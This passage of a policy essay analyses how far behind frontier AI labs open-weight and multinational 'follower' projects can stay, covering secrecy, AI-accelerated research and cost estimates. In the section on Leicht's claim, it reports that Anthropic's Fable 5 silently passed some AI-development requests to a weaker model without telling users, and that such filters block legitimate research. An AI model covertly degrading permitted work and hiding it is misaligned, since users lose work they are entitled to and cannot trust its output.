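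Other companies have become more open. With ERNIE 4.5, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, although it first removed some of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. As long as at least one strong developer keeps releasing its best model, the others can close theirs without much effect on followers. By late 2026, followers depended heavily on Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek for these releases.

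A follower that starts from another company's weights depends on that company continuing to release them. Moonshot's history gives a rough idea of how long the last download would stay useful if the releases stopped. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Moonshot developed K2's base through three further releases and gained 11 ECI points, about as much as the frontier gained over the same period. But it did more than post-training, since Epoch AI's compute estimate for K2.5 is nearly twice the total for the original K2.

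If open releases stopped tomorrow, a capable follower might stay competitive for most of a year by using the last good base model. A follower that had never done its own pre-training would have to learn how during that year, while also finding the chips and data.

Such a stop is plausible. In a November 2025 memo, Abecassis and colleagues argued that national security agencies would press for an end to open releases once the models became dangerous enough, as governments had restricted nuclear technology and cryptography. They were also arguing for a multinational frontier project, so they had a reason to stress the weakness of the alternatives. But some open models do now have dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

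Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes American labs taking up the argument too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Even so, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Only the Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so an American rule could not prevent such releases.

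### Which routes stay open

Each kind of secrecy blocks some of the routes by which knowledge reaches followers and leaves others open.

| What leaders withhold | What followers lose | What followers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Training details | Settings, and warnings about failed approaches | New hires, other followers' papers, their own experiments |
| Knowledge shared between teams | Hires who understand a whole method | Several hires, published results |
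| Weights | A base model and its token probabilities | The model's answers, other open models |
| Access to the model | Answers to train on, and the chance to test it | Announced results, new hires, rivals' models |
| The model's existence | Proof that something is possible | Independent rediscovery, leaks, rivals' models |

The replication histories suggest that hiding results, the last row of the table, would hurt a strong follower most. Such a lab gains more from learning that something works than from learning the details. Leading labs have not gone that far. Anthropic published test scores for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and both labs have been eager to publicise their mathematical results.

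Leicht is right that followers cannot distil a model that is hidden from them, but the claim that they also cannot guess what the best models are like is too strong. A competitor could learn from Anthropic's announcement that a general-purpose model was able to find and exploit flaws in the world's main operating systems, which is a good reason to put more effort into training for that ability. It could not learn how much compute the model took or which training tasks mattered.

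Rival labs' releases further weaken any one lab's secrecy. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers. AISI groups the two models together because of their sharp improvement in hacking ability. Followers that could not learn from Mythos Preview could use GPT-5.5 instead.

In general, outsiders get a capability as soon as the first lab releases it. Suppose three labs reach the same level in January, February and March, and plan to hold their models for six months, four months and one month. Outsiders get the capability in April from the lab that reached it last, even though the other two are still withholding their models. To keep a capability from followers, all the leading labs would have to withhold their models at about the same time, either by agreement or because a government made them. The government's intervention in the summer of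 2026 is therefore a more serious warning for followers than Anthropic's own decision in April.

The routes that remain are also less useful to a new project than to an established one. Rediscovery takes research compute and experienced staff, and it is hard to hire people from a leading lab without offering them good colleagues and plenty of chips. A project that planned to rely mainly on open weights and purchased outputs would lose both if the leading labs and the Chinese labs became more closed at the same time.

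### Why secrecy has had little visible effect so far

Leading labs were saying very little about their methods by the end of 2024, but followers kept pace through the next two years. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics within months, the lag of open-weight models on the ECI has shown no clear trend since early 2025, and AISI found open models getting closer to the frontier on hacking. If secrecy about methods were enough to stop followers, they should have fallen further behind by now.

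This evidence is much less informative about secrecy over models. For nearly all of that time, followers could use the leaders' best models within weeks or months of their completion and read detailed papers from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mythos Preview was the first clear break with that pattern, and by early December 2026 it was only eight months old. Models that labs began to withhold in the autumn could not yet have affected anything a follower had released.

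Leading labs also have strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models. They need the income to pay for chips, and a lab that holds back while its rival sells will lose customers. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly. It had already concluded that Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and it limited only the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, which suggests that the pressure to release is real.

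But a lab can earn money from a model without selling direct access to it. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let customers benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, might pay for a list of promising molecules without ever using the model itself. Followers could distil almost nothing from such a product. If this business were as profitable as selling access, the commercial argument for release would be much weaker. Labs might also prefer to keep a model to themselves if it speeds up their own research.

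### Signs that secrecy is slowing followers

The clearest sign that withholding slows followers would be a growing lag between when a leader's staff first use a model and when a follower matches it, measured on held-out tests over several generations. The follower's compute relative to the leaders' would have to stay about the same, because a relative decline would lengthen the lag by itself. The usual measure, the lag behind public releases, would not work because it can shrink when leaders wait longer to release their models.

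An earlier sign would be a new method that nobody outside the leading labs managed to copy. The first public match for o1 in mathematics took about four months. If a leader demonstrated something comparable and no follower had matched it after a year, secrecy would be a likely cause, although a shortage of compute could also explain it.

The mathematical results from the unreleased models offer a test of this kind. If followers are six to nine months behind the internal frontier, one of them should be solving open problems of similar difficulty by about the summer of 2027. The test would need different problems, because followers can now train their models on the published proofs.

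Outsiders will need better information to measure the true lag. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of unreleased models are especially hard to assess. Even Anthropic was less sure than before about Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. New laws in California and New York should help a little. Delaney and colleagues explain that these laws require frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, in principle every three months. If those reports included the date staff began using each model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, anyone could add the holding time to the measured lag.

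## Whether AI-assisted research widens the gap

Leading labs increasingly use their own models for research, so a better model helps them build the next one sooner. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Followers will fall further behind if they get less help from AI than the leaders did at the same stage, but nobody appears to have measured how much help they get.

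### How the feedback works

The leader's staff can use a new model before anyone else. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called the unreleased Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage". Sottiaux said it raised productivity so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. Epoch AI points out that a lab with more chips can also run more copies of the best models, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same.

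If a follower stays a fixed time behind the frontier, the gap between their scores grows as the frontier speeds up. For example, if the frontier's pace doubled every year, the score gap for a follower that stayed six months behind would also double every year.

Whether the lag also grows depends on how fast each lab gets through the same stretch of progress. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's staff each produced 2.5 times as much code as before AI agents, according to figures in a post by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. By the second quarter of 2026, they produced 8 times as much. A follower six months behind, getting the same help from its own agents, would be at 2.5 times when Anthropic was at 8. It would reach 8 times six months later, so its lag would stay at six months. The lag would grow if the follower got less out of equally good agents, for example because it had fewer chips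 to run them on.

### The lag when the leader speeds up

Suppose a leader and a follower have been advancing at the same pace, six months apart, with the follower relying partly on copying. AI then makes the leader's research *s* times as fast, while the follower's pace stays the same. In a year, the follower covers ground that took the leader only 1/*s* of a year. Its lag therefore grows each year by

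12 × (1 − 1/*s*) months.

A follower with access to near-frontier agents speeds up too. In the table, its assumed gain from them is half of the leader's.

| Leader's speed-up (*s*) | Months added to the lag per year, with good agents | Months added per year, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

If AI sped up the leader's research by 10 percent, the effect would be hard to notice in the measured lags. If it sped up that research tenfold, a follower without good agents would fall almost eleven months further behind each year, while a follower that got the same speed-up would fall no further behind.

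When the leader speeds up, the lag holds steady for the first six months because the follower is still matching advances that the leader made at its old pace. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that the leader has not recently sped up.

The table also assumes that a wider gap does not give the follower more to copy. In Gan's model of diffusion it does, and if the follower closes 13 percent of the gap every month, its lag can never exceed 7.7 months, however fast the leader moves. This limit is probably too optimistic for very large speed-ups, because the follower would have to absorb discoveries ever faster.

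### More code does not mean equally faster research

Controlled trials have found the smallest effects. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task, and tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A second trial began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18 percent for developers returning from the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

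The second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Also, the agents that labs used in 2026 didn't exist when the trial began.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, partly because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an elaborate dashboard. Even these lower figures may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

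Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports results on a standard experimental task with a fixed goal, making a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52× with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

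Judging what to try next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and had Mythos Preview suggest the next step. Another Claude model rated its suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, Claude models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

Kwa uses the increase in code to estimate the increase in research output. Under a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, research output per person grows with the square root of the amount of code, so 8 times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. After allowing for wordier and less useful code, Kwa estimates an increase of about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

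Research also needs compute for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour means how much faster the staff effectively work. With the same compute, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research does not affect. On these assumptions, eight times as much code makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Redwood's own guess for labour in the Mythos Preview period was lower, at 1.55 times, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

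### Measurements inside the leading labs

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

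When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. In the table, a speed-up of 1.4 adds at most 3.4 months a year to followers' lag, and a speed-up of 1.9 would add at most 5.7.

Deciding how much of the acceleration to credit to AI also takes judgment. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, says that Anthropic had already found its progress speeding up by between 1.86 and 4.28 times, depending on where it split the data. Anthropic then credited human research. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator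 in the private version of the same report.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes its rivals could benefit from knowing how it works.

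OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models, so human engineers could still be a bottleneck.

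### Forecasts and their assumptions

Some forecasters expect the feedback to become much stronger soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But in September Anthropic still judged its Mythos 5.1 model to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

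The forecasts differ mainly in how much weight they give to compute as a limit on research. Redwood's formula implies that staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood estimates that the figure would be about 8 times under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's statement implied roughly 40 times, which Redwood finds very hard to believe.

These forecasts are about leading labs, but Redwood's formula can also be applied to a follower. Suppose AI makes the leader's staff four times as fast and the follower's staff twice as fast, with no change in the compute ratio. The leader's overall progress then becomes about 1.8 times as fast and the follower's about 1.3 times, so the lag grows by about three months a year. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these the lag would grow by 1.7 and 3.9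 months a year, respectively.

Redwood's calculation leaves out diminishing returns. If new ideas become harder to find, the leader will run into the harder problems first, which should help followers keep up. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where compute alone limits progress, AI systems doing research would not speed up the leader at all. So far, METR's findings are evidence against that extreme case.

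### Why followers might keep up

Limited compute constrains the leader, but it also constrains a follower with good agents. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue. A follower with a tenth of the compute would reach that point sooner, because its agents could propose many more experiments than it could run.

Good agents are also widely available. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis considers capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic so much money. A follower that uses a model better than its own gets more help than the leader had at the same stage, and could even narrow the gap.

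Buying AI agents need not cost much at first. Liberty reports that OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. At that rate, 250 researchers working 250 days a year would cost about $38 million in AI use. But some researchers' bills reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. If all 250 researchers used that much, the cost would be $1.4 billion a year. Leaders also pay less than customers because they run their own models.

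A third possibility is that the leader's discoveries make catching up easier. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which methods improve, so that the catch-up rate rises from 10× to 100× a year. If followers get all the improvements, the lag formula predicts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 4.4 months behind instead of 7.1. If they get none of the extra improvements, the same follower would fall about 4.4 months further behind every year. The effect of faster research on followers therefore depends heavily on secrecy.

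Followers had not visibly fallen further behind by late 2026. Zhipu soon came close to Mythos Preview's hacking score, which suggests that it matched some of the progress made in the faster period without a long delay, though only on one kind of skill.

### Leicht's claim and the limits on leaders' agents

Leicht argues that a permanent follower can't match a frontier where each gain speeds up the next, because its own coding agents will always be too weak. He expects the problem to get worse as leaders' internal agents pull further ahead of the ones they sell. Unlike a permanent follower, a project that aimed for the frontier would eventually have frontier agents of its own.

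Leicht is right that such a follower would work more slowly than the leader at any given time, and the gap in capability would probably grow. But the lag in months need not grow, because the leader had equally weak agents when it was at the follower's stage, and the follower can also copy the leader and buy help. Leicht's claim becomes much stronger if leaders stop selling that help.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had limited the model's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", such as building pre-training systems, large-scale training infrastructure or AI chips. Anthropic said it did this because recent models can speed up their own development. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the limits as aimed at rivals, especially in China.

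The limits were originally invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reports that the model would pass some requests to a weaker one without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but did not remove them (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It is unclear whether the limits also apply to newer models such as Fable 5.2.

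*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research is extremely blurry, so filters like these will block some legitimate work. A follower could still use Fable for ordinary programming and switch to a competitor's model or an open one for the blocked tasks. If all the leading labs adopted similar limits, the follower would have to rely on open models for those tasks, and these are several months older.

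Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued for the opposite restriction in a comment quoted by Fortune. To slow down self-improvement, he said, the leading lab should not use its best model for frontier development, while everyone else should have access to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made a partly similar proposal. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes it as a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to develop a better one. Patel would also require the lab to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Followers could then use each new model in their own development before the leader could, unless the terms of use still barred them.

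The leader's speed-up is the most directly measured of these considerations, although the measurements come mainly from one company and cover little more than a year. Benchmarks and prices also give a fair idea of which agents followers can get. The weights for labour and compute in Redwood's formula are expert guesses, and nobody has measured how much of the leaders' faster progress reaches followers. A METR-style assessment at Moonshot or Zhipu would show whether followers are getting as much from their agents as Anthropic did at the same stage.

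## Plans and cost estimates for a multinational follower

A group of countries could probably stay twelve months behind the frontier for $20 billion to $30 billion over four years. Staying six months behind would cost closer to $100 billion, and the most detailed estimate for a project that reaches the frontier is $500 billion. The two follower estimates are rough and depend on the United States letting the project buy chips.

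### A shared open model behind the frontier

*Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, proposes that middle powers (here, countries with large economies but no frontier lab) jointly fund an open-weight model "one or two tiers behind the frontier". It does not specify how many months a tier is.

They argue that a business can switch models by changing a setting, so a lab that raises its prices loses customers. Cheap open models also limit how high prices can go. When they wrote, MiniMax charged $1.15 per million output tokens for M2.5, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. If this competition lasts, most of the profit from AI will go to chip suppliers and to companies that use models well, and Europe can do well without a frontier lab.

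The shared model would give its members a fallback if a foreign government rationed access to the best models or if one provider tried to lock in the market. If neither happened, the members would still own a useful computing cluster.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo call the project "probably affordable" but give no budget. They cite private AI investment in 2025 of $286 billion in the United States and only $12.4 billion in China, which implies that Chinese labs follow closely on a small fraction of the money. This comparison makes following look cheaper than it is, because the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

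Two replies printed beneath the essay disagree with it for different reasons. One is by someone who co-wrote an earlier plan for a "CERN for AI", a public lab modelled on Europe's particle physics centre. This respondent no longer favours a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier, but also distrusts strategies that rely on open models, because CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to show that open models were falling further behind and that their developers were inflating results. CAISI's work only weakly supports either claim, since it reproduced DeepSeek's own science score and found a shorter lag for the next Chinese model it assessed.

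The other reader asks why Europe should pay to compete in an unprofitable market. If models are becoming a commodity, Europe could buy them and support companies that build on them. This is a strong objection to the shared model as a business, but a weaker one if the model is insurance against the market failing. Chinese developers already provide much of that insurance by publishing their models' weights for free. A new open model would add most if they stopped, or if the project's members could not trust Chinese models in sensitive systems.

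### The case for a joint frontier lab

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build a frontier lab together. Their *Blueprint* of November 2025 accepts that fast-following may be adequate for many commercial uses, but raises four objections to relying on it. Later events support some of these objections better than others.

They warn that foreign suppliers can withdraw access, and that even open models come with licence restrictions, such as Llama's ban on most military uses. Seven months later, an order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. According to Brookings, it barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. The warning was right, but a follower that trains its own model from scratch avoids most of the problem.

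Their second objection is that security agencies will probably push to end powerful open releases, which would let the gap grow. So far, Moonshot and Zhipu have kept publishing their models, and the public lag has not visibly grown.

Their third objection is that high fixed costs and low serving costs push AI towards monopoly. No lab has a monopoly so far, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. But the leaders' revenue has grown quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier.

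That growth also supports their last objection, that following needs ever larger subsidies because the leaders can pay for new models out of revenue and followers cannot. (They add that weaker models make the wider economy less efficient, and that AI-assisted research could widen the gap.) Epoch AI has collected accounts that allow a comparison for 2025:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Zhipu, six months |
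|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total expenses | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Share of expenses covered by revenue | 46% | 17% | 9% |
| Compute for research and training | $4,100m | $142m | $183m |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about 96 percent of its operating costs. A public follower should therefore expect to need subsidies for years, even with a good model.

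The *Blueprint* is less convincing on whether its own alternative would work. Abecassis and colleagues say that a partnership need not match American spending, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier for less. Because both companies are followers, their record is evidence that a cheaper project can follow but does not show that one could lead.

The memo's cost projections extend past trends from two of xAI's models, Grok 4 for training runs and Grok 3 for clusters:

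| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

These are prices for one run or one cluster, and the training figure excludes staff. A government that budgeted only for the run would have about a tenth of the money it needed, because final runs are a small part of what labs spend on research and training. The projections may also be low, since Anthropic's chief executive predicted runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

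Abecassis and colleagues use Epoch AI's data on computing clusters to estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. In October 2025 the data covered the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The data must be far from complete, since Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The shares are more useful than the totals, provided that the missing chips are distributed among countries in similar proportions.

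On these figures, the other G7 countries together have 7 percent as much compute as the United States, but a joint project would be trying to catch up with a single lab. If the largest lab had a quarter of America's compute, the six countries would have 29 percent as much as that lab. That would be enough for a six-month lag at the central catch-up rate, if they could take all of those chips from their current users.

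Pooling makes economic sense for training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the same case, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training, and each can pay for its own use.

### Leicht's frontier project

Leicht put a price on such a lab in June 2026, and warned that his compute figures might be "off by a lot":

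| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | $275–300bn |
| Political support, such as payments to host regions and cheaper power for industry | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the data centres open | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
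| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |

The chips roughly match what one major American lab already has on order. Most of the staff budget would go to about 3,000 technical employees. Their pay would average over $3 million a year each because the project could not offer shares in a company about to go public. Some items look generous. For example, Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than half of that at the salaries he suggests, $5 million to $8 million a year.

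Leicht doubts that governments will pay this much, but he thinks a cheaper follower would not serve its purpose. He argues that its owners would most need it if the US government tightly restricted the best models and those models decided economic and military contests. In that case, the follower could not see the models it is meant to copy, and having the second-best models would not help. If access stays open instead, the follower is unnecessary because importing models is cheaper than building them.

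In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguished two kinds of fast follower. One works independently, spends almost as much as a frontier lab and is four months slower. The other copies what it can see of frontier labs' work, so it depends on that work staying visible, which worries Leicht. Moonshot's low compute budget suggests that this second, cheaper kind has been possible so far.

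But several situations fall between his two extremes, such as a short cut-off. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and a country with its own model could have kept essential services running even if that model was not the best. Leicht had already suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies might keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback in case they were cut off.

Restrictions can also be partial. The safeguards on Fable 5, for example, still let a follower learn from the model on most subjects. A fallback can be useful even if no one switches to it, because a supplier gains less by threatening a customer who has an alternative. Leicht concedes that open followers reduce American leverage "a bit".

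Leicht's argument is hardest to defend for a government that does not yet know which future it faces. He expects his own project to first produce a model a few months behind the frontier and to reach the frontier perhaps two years after launch, so it would be a follower for much of that time. A coalition that already had a follower project would start with chips, working software and experienced staff, all of which a coalition that waited for proof of a lockdown would lack. His partial answer is that the best researchers will not join what they see as a failed company. A follower that fell far behind could therefore be a poor foundation for anything more ambitious.

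He is still right about a complete and lasting lockdown. The follower would at once lose its teacher models, its best coding agents and its ability to see what it is trying to match, and its lag would probably grow.

### Pricing a follower

Anthropic's spending is a convenient starting point because the company has published accounts. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of the first-half total, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If research and training take two thirds of the current total, they cost about $27 billion a year.

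OpenAI's accounts lead to a similar figure. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors puts OpenAI's reported 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. If half of those payments bought compute for research and training, and that spending tripled in 2026, in line with You's estimate of OpenAI's growth, it would reach about $25 billion.

Under the lag formula, the follower's share is 10 to 26 percent for a six-month lag and 1 to 7 percent for a twelve-month lag. Applied to $27 billion, that is $2.7 billion to $7 billion a year for the six-month lag and $0.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year for the twelve-month lag. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so even $7 billion would cover less than six months of that rent.

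But the follower's costs rise with the leader's spending. The next table starts from late-2026 spending and assumes a catch-up rate of 10× and that each dollar buys 25 percent more compute every year. The follower needs a larger share when the leader grows more slowly. For a six-month lag, the share is 20 percent in the first row and 14 percent in the last.

| Yearly growth in leader's spending | Leader's compute bill over four years | Follower six months behind | Follower twelve months behind |
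|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $600bn | $81bn | $16bn |
| 3× | $1,600bn | $176bn | $29bn |
| 4× | $3,400bn | $325bn | $46bn |

The first row is the most plausible. At 3× growth, Anthropic would be spending over $1 trillion in the fourth year alone. Downing reports chip contracts worth about $800 billion, which is much closer to the first row's total, although the contracts may run longer than four years.

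The catch-up rate matters about as much as the leader's growth. If spending doubles every year but the catch-up rate is only 3×, the six-month follower costs $148 billion and the twelve-month follower costs $54 billion. At 20×, they cost $57 billion and $8 billion.

These prices cover only compute for research and training, and they apply to a follower that is as efficient as other good followers. A new lab half as efficient would pay twice as much. The lags are measured on release day and grow until the next release. To average six months behind with a new model every three months, the follower would need $121 billion instead of $81 billion, and to average twelve it would need $24 billion instead of $16 billion.

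Staff would add less. A team of 300, about the size that Brand reported for Chinese labs, would cost $1 billion a year at the average pay in Leicht's plan. In 2025, MiniMax's total expenses were 2.2 times its spending on research and training compute, and Zhipu's were 1.7 times, but these ratios should fall as the compute bill grows. Serving users is a separate cost, which each country could cover on its own.

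Brookings judges that the most plausible European and national funding schemes can provide tens of billions of dollars. That would cover the cost of a twelve-month follower, while a six-month follower could use up all of it.

### Getting the chips

A follower needs far fewer chips than a leader. If a leader needs Leicht's figure of 3 million chips, 20 percent of that is 600,000 and 4 percent is 120,000. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000, and Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The five "gigafactories" that the European Union had planned for 2027 would have had over 100,000 chips each, so together they might nearly have supported a follower six months behind, if it had exclusive use of them.

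Money may not be enough to get the chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis projection that AI processors will take 90 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year supply contracts that a newcomer could not quickly match.

The project would also need American permission. Brookings lists ways Washington could apply pressure, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud computing and threats to security cooperation. Using fewer chips might attract less attention, but Washington could still object to a less ambitious project. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open-weight follower four months behind would give everyone, including terrorists, each dangerous new capability within four months, and American labs would have only those four months to sell it exclusively.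 The open weights that Garicano and Saa-Requejo want could therefore make chips harder to obtain. A twelve-month lag, or a decision to withhold dangerous capabilities, should cause less alarm.

Middle powers have some leverage. Chip production depends on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese equipment, and Leicht proposes that they threaten to restrict these supplies if Washington blocks chip sales to the project. Brookings advises against using the supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes using the same leverage to bargain for access to American models before anyone spends $500 billion. But guywj admits that the Dutch monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines has so far given the Netherlands almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate in trade, finance and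 defence. A coalition might do better than the Netherlands did alone, but nobody has tried it.

### The cost of deciding slowly

The European Union announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and opened the tender on 30 July 2026, nearly 18 months later. During that time, the public contribution fell from a hoped-for €20 billion to at most €10 billion. Private investors are expected to add at least €20 billion. Brookings blames much of Europe's slowness on member states competing over who hosts the computers, whose company leads and who pays. Changes to the EU's long-term budget also need unanimous agreement.

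If the leader's spending doubles every year, a delay of 18 months makes each year of following cost 2.8 times as much. Leicht expects a delay of just six months to add at least $100 billion to the cost of his frontier project. He proposes that every member pay in at the start, with no right to withdraw the money, and that a single company run the work. The *Blueprint* similarly proposes having a few core sites and letting managers act without consulting every government.

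A smaller coalition could decide faster but would have less to bargain with. Leicht thinks South Korea, Japan and Britain would probably stay out at first to protect their relations with Washington. Without them, the project couldn't use Korean memory chips or Japanese equipment as leverage. Money would be less of an obstacle for a small group that accepted a twelve-month lag. Its compute would cost about $1.1 billion in the first year and $8.6 billion in the fourth, and South Korea alone has earmarked $3.5 billion for its own project.
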